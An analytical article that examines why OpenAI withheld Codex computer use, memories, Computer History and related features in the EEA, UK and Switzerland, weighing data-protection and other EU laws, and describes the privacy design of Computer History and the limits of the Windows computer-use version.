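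The law evidently didn't prevent the release. The June changelog describes computer use in Europe the same way as elsewhere, as seeing, clicking and typing in desktop apps. If data protection was the reason for the delay, OpenAI probably needed time for legal review rather than a redesign.

The geography also fits, because OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) covers the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, the same area as the exclusion. However, OpenAI (2024) named its Irish company as responsible for personal data in the EEA and Switzerland and a US company in the UK, so these territories didn't share a single legal arrangement.

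The EU's **Digital Markets Act** places duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that the European Commission designates individually. Its designations in 2023 and 2024 included Apple and Microsoft but not OpenAI. The law could still have affected Codex indirectly if Apple or Microsoft had withheld something Codex needed, but there is no sign of this. Codex uses Mac permissions that other automation tools also use in Europe.

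Apple did cite this law in 2024 when it withheld iPhone Mirroring from the EU. Unlike Apple's exclusion, OpenAI's also covered the UK and Switzerland, where the law doesn't apply.

The EU's AI Act also doesn't apply as domestic law in the UK or Switzerland. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, among other duties. OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it intended to sign the code of practice for such models. These duties concern the model, whereas in April OpenAI withheld particular features and kept offering Codex itself in Europe.

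The Act has stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but they hadn't taken effect by June 2026. They also wouldn't automatically apply to a general tool for clicking through apps.

OpenAI may have grouped the UK and Switzerland with the EU for convenience, so an EU law could still be the reason. But of these three explanations, only data protection fits both the regions affected and what the feature does.

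### What the other delays suggest

OpenAI's treatment of memories supports the data protection explanation. In Europe, Codex creates memories only if the user turns the feature on. The GDPR requires default settings that use only the personal data needed for each purpose, which would be a good reason to leave memories off by default. Windows Report's *Codex App Users in Europe Get Computer Use, Memories, Chrome Extension* also attributes the setting to stricter privacy rules, but this is the outlet's interpretation. Computer use needed no similar change because it does nothing until the user installs the plugin and approves an app.

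OpenAI released Record & Replay, which turns a recorded demonstration into a reusable skill, two days after computer use arrived in Europe. Record & Replay was not available in Europe at launch. OpenAI therefore seems to have reviewed features separately, even when one depended on another.

But OpenAI has also held back features that don't watch the user's desktop. In July it excluded the same regions from public publishing with ChatGPT Sites, which creates and hosts websites. Publishing raises other legal questions, such as who must remove illegal content.

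On 29 September OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working on a computer in the cloud. It excluded Pro subscribers in Europe but announced no such exclusion for Business Premium customers. Data protection law could explain the difference, because OpenAI normally decides how to use data from personal accounts and bears the main responsibility for it, while business customers often take on that role for their own accounts. But the first release of Computer History excluded European businesses too, so this distinction doesn't explain every case.

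OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing its risk assessment for computer use, if it made one. The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish such assessments.

### Computer History

Computer use lets the agent act in apps, while Computer History records what the user does on a Mac so that ChatGPT and Codex can refer to it later. For example, someone who compared three hotels on Monday could ask ChatGPT on Tuesday to continue, without listing the hotels again.

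Computer History replaced Chronicle on 13 August, according to *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* (Hall, 2026). Chronicle used screenshots, whereas Computer History records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps through the Mac's accessibility system. It doesn't record the screen or sound, and it leaves out private browsing.

Avoiding screenshots reduces what the feature collects, but a record of typing can still be revealing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* that the resulting memories are unencrypted text files on the Mac, where any program running under the same macOS account could read them. The Mac deletes the temporary event files after 48 hours, and OpenAI says it processes the events on its servers without keeping them.

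Computer History requires the Memories setting and is off by default in every region. At work, an administrator has to allow it before an employee can turn it on. Users can choose which apps and websites to include. IT Brief New Zealand reports that they can also delete the last ten minutes, hour or day of history, or all of it.

OpenAI first released the feature to Pro, Business and Enterprise users outside the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. It lifted the regional limit a week later, on 20 August. Notebookcheck confirms the date and that the feature was initially switched off. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) lists the same expansion for Business customers. Articles from the first week are therefore out of date on where the feature is available.

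The short delay is hard to explain by the amount of data alone. OpenAI had already offered Chronicle in Europe, although it captured the screen, but initially withheld a replacement that took no screenshots. A separate legal review for each new feature would explain this, and the earlier work on Chronicle may have made the second review quicker.

### The Windows version

On Windows, Codex moves the real pointer, types, and brings the app it is using to the front. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* explains that Codex can't work in the background while the user keeps working in the same Windows session. A developer who asks Codex to test a sign-up form has to stop using that session until the test is finished.

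*Codex Computer Use on Windows* attributes the restriction to Codex's use of screenshots of the visible desktop, where another window on top would hide the app it needs. This explanation doesn't come from OpenAI, and it may not apply to newer versions. By August, the Windows plugin had functions for reading individual windows. This suggests that Codex no longer relies only on a picture of the whole desktop, though it doesn't prove that Codex can click in a covered window.

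Windows itself doesn't rule out background work. Microsoft's accessibility system, UI Automation, lets a program press many buttons without moving the pointer, much as the Mac's accessibility system does. *UFO2* takes a different approach and gives its agent a second Windows session. The restriction therefore seems to come from how OpenAI built its Windows version, although it could still be hard to make background input reliable across many Windows apps.

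OpenAI mainly suggests that Windows users leave the PC and steer the work from a phone or from Codex on a Mac. The PC must stay unlocked and online. OpenAI has announced locked use only for the Mac, so anyone who walks past a Windows PC left running this way in an office can access its desktop.

OpenAI has narrowed other gaps between the two versions. By late August, a Windows PC could control Codex on other devices, which it couldn't do at launch. Appshots came to Windows on 11 September. Users take one by pressing both Alt keys.

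OpenAI announced no background computer use for Windows in its release notes up to 30 October. In July it said that people using ChatGPT Voice on Mac or Windows could receive updates while tasks "continue in the background". This means that users can keep talking to ChatGPT while its agents work, but not that the agents work without taking over the pointer. OpenAI may have added the feature to Windows without announcing it. A user could check by opening a text editor, starting a Codex task in another app, and continuing to type.
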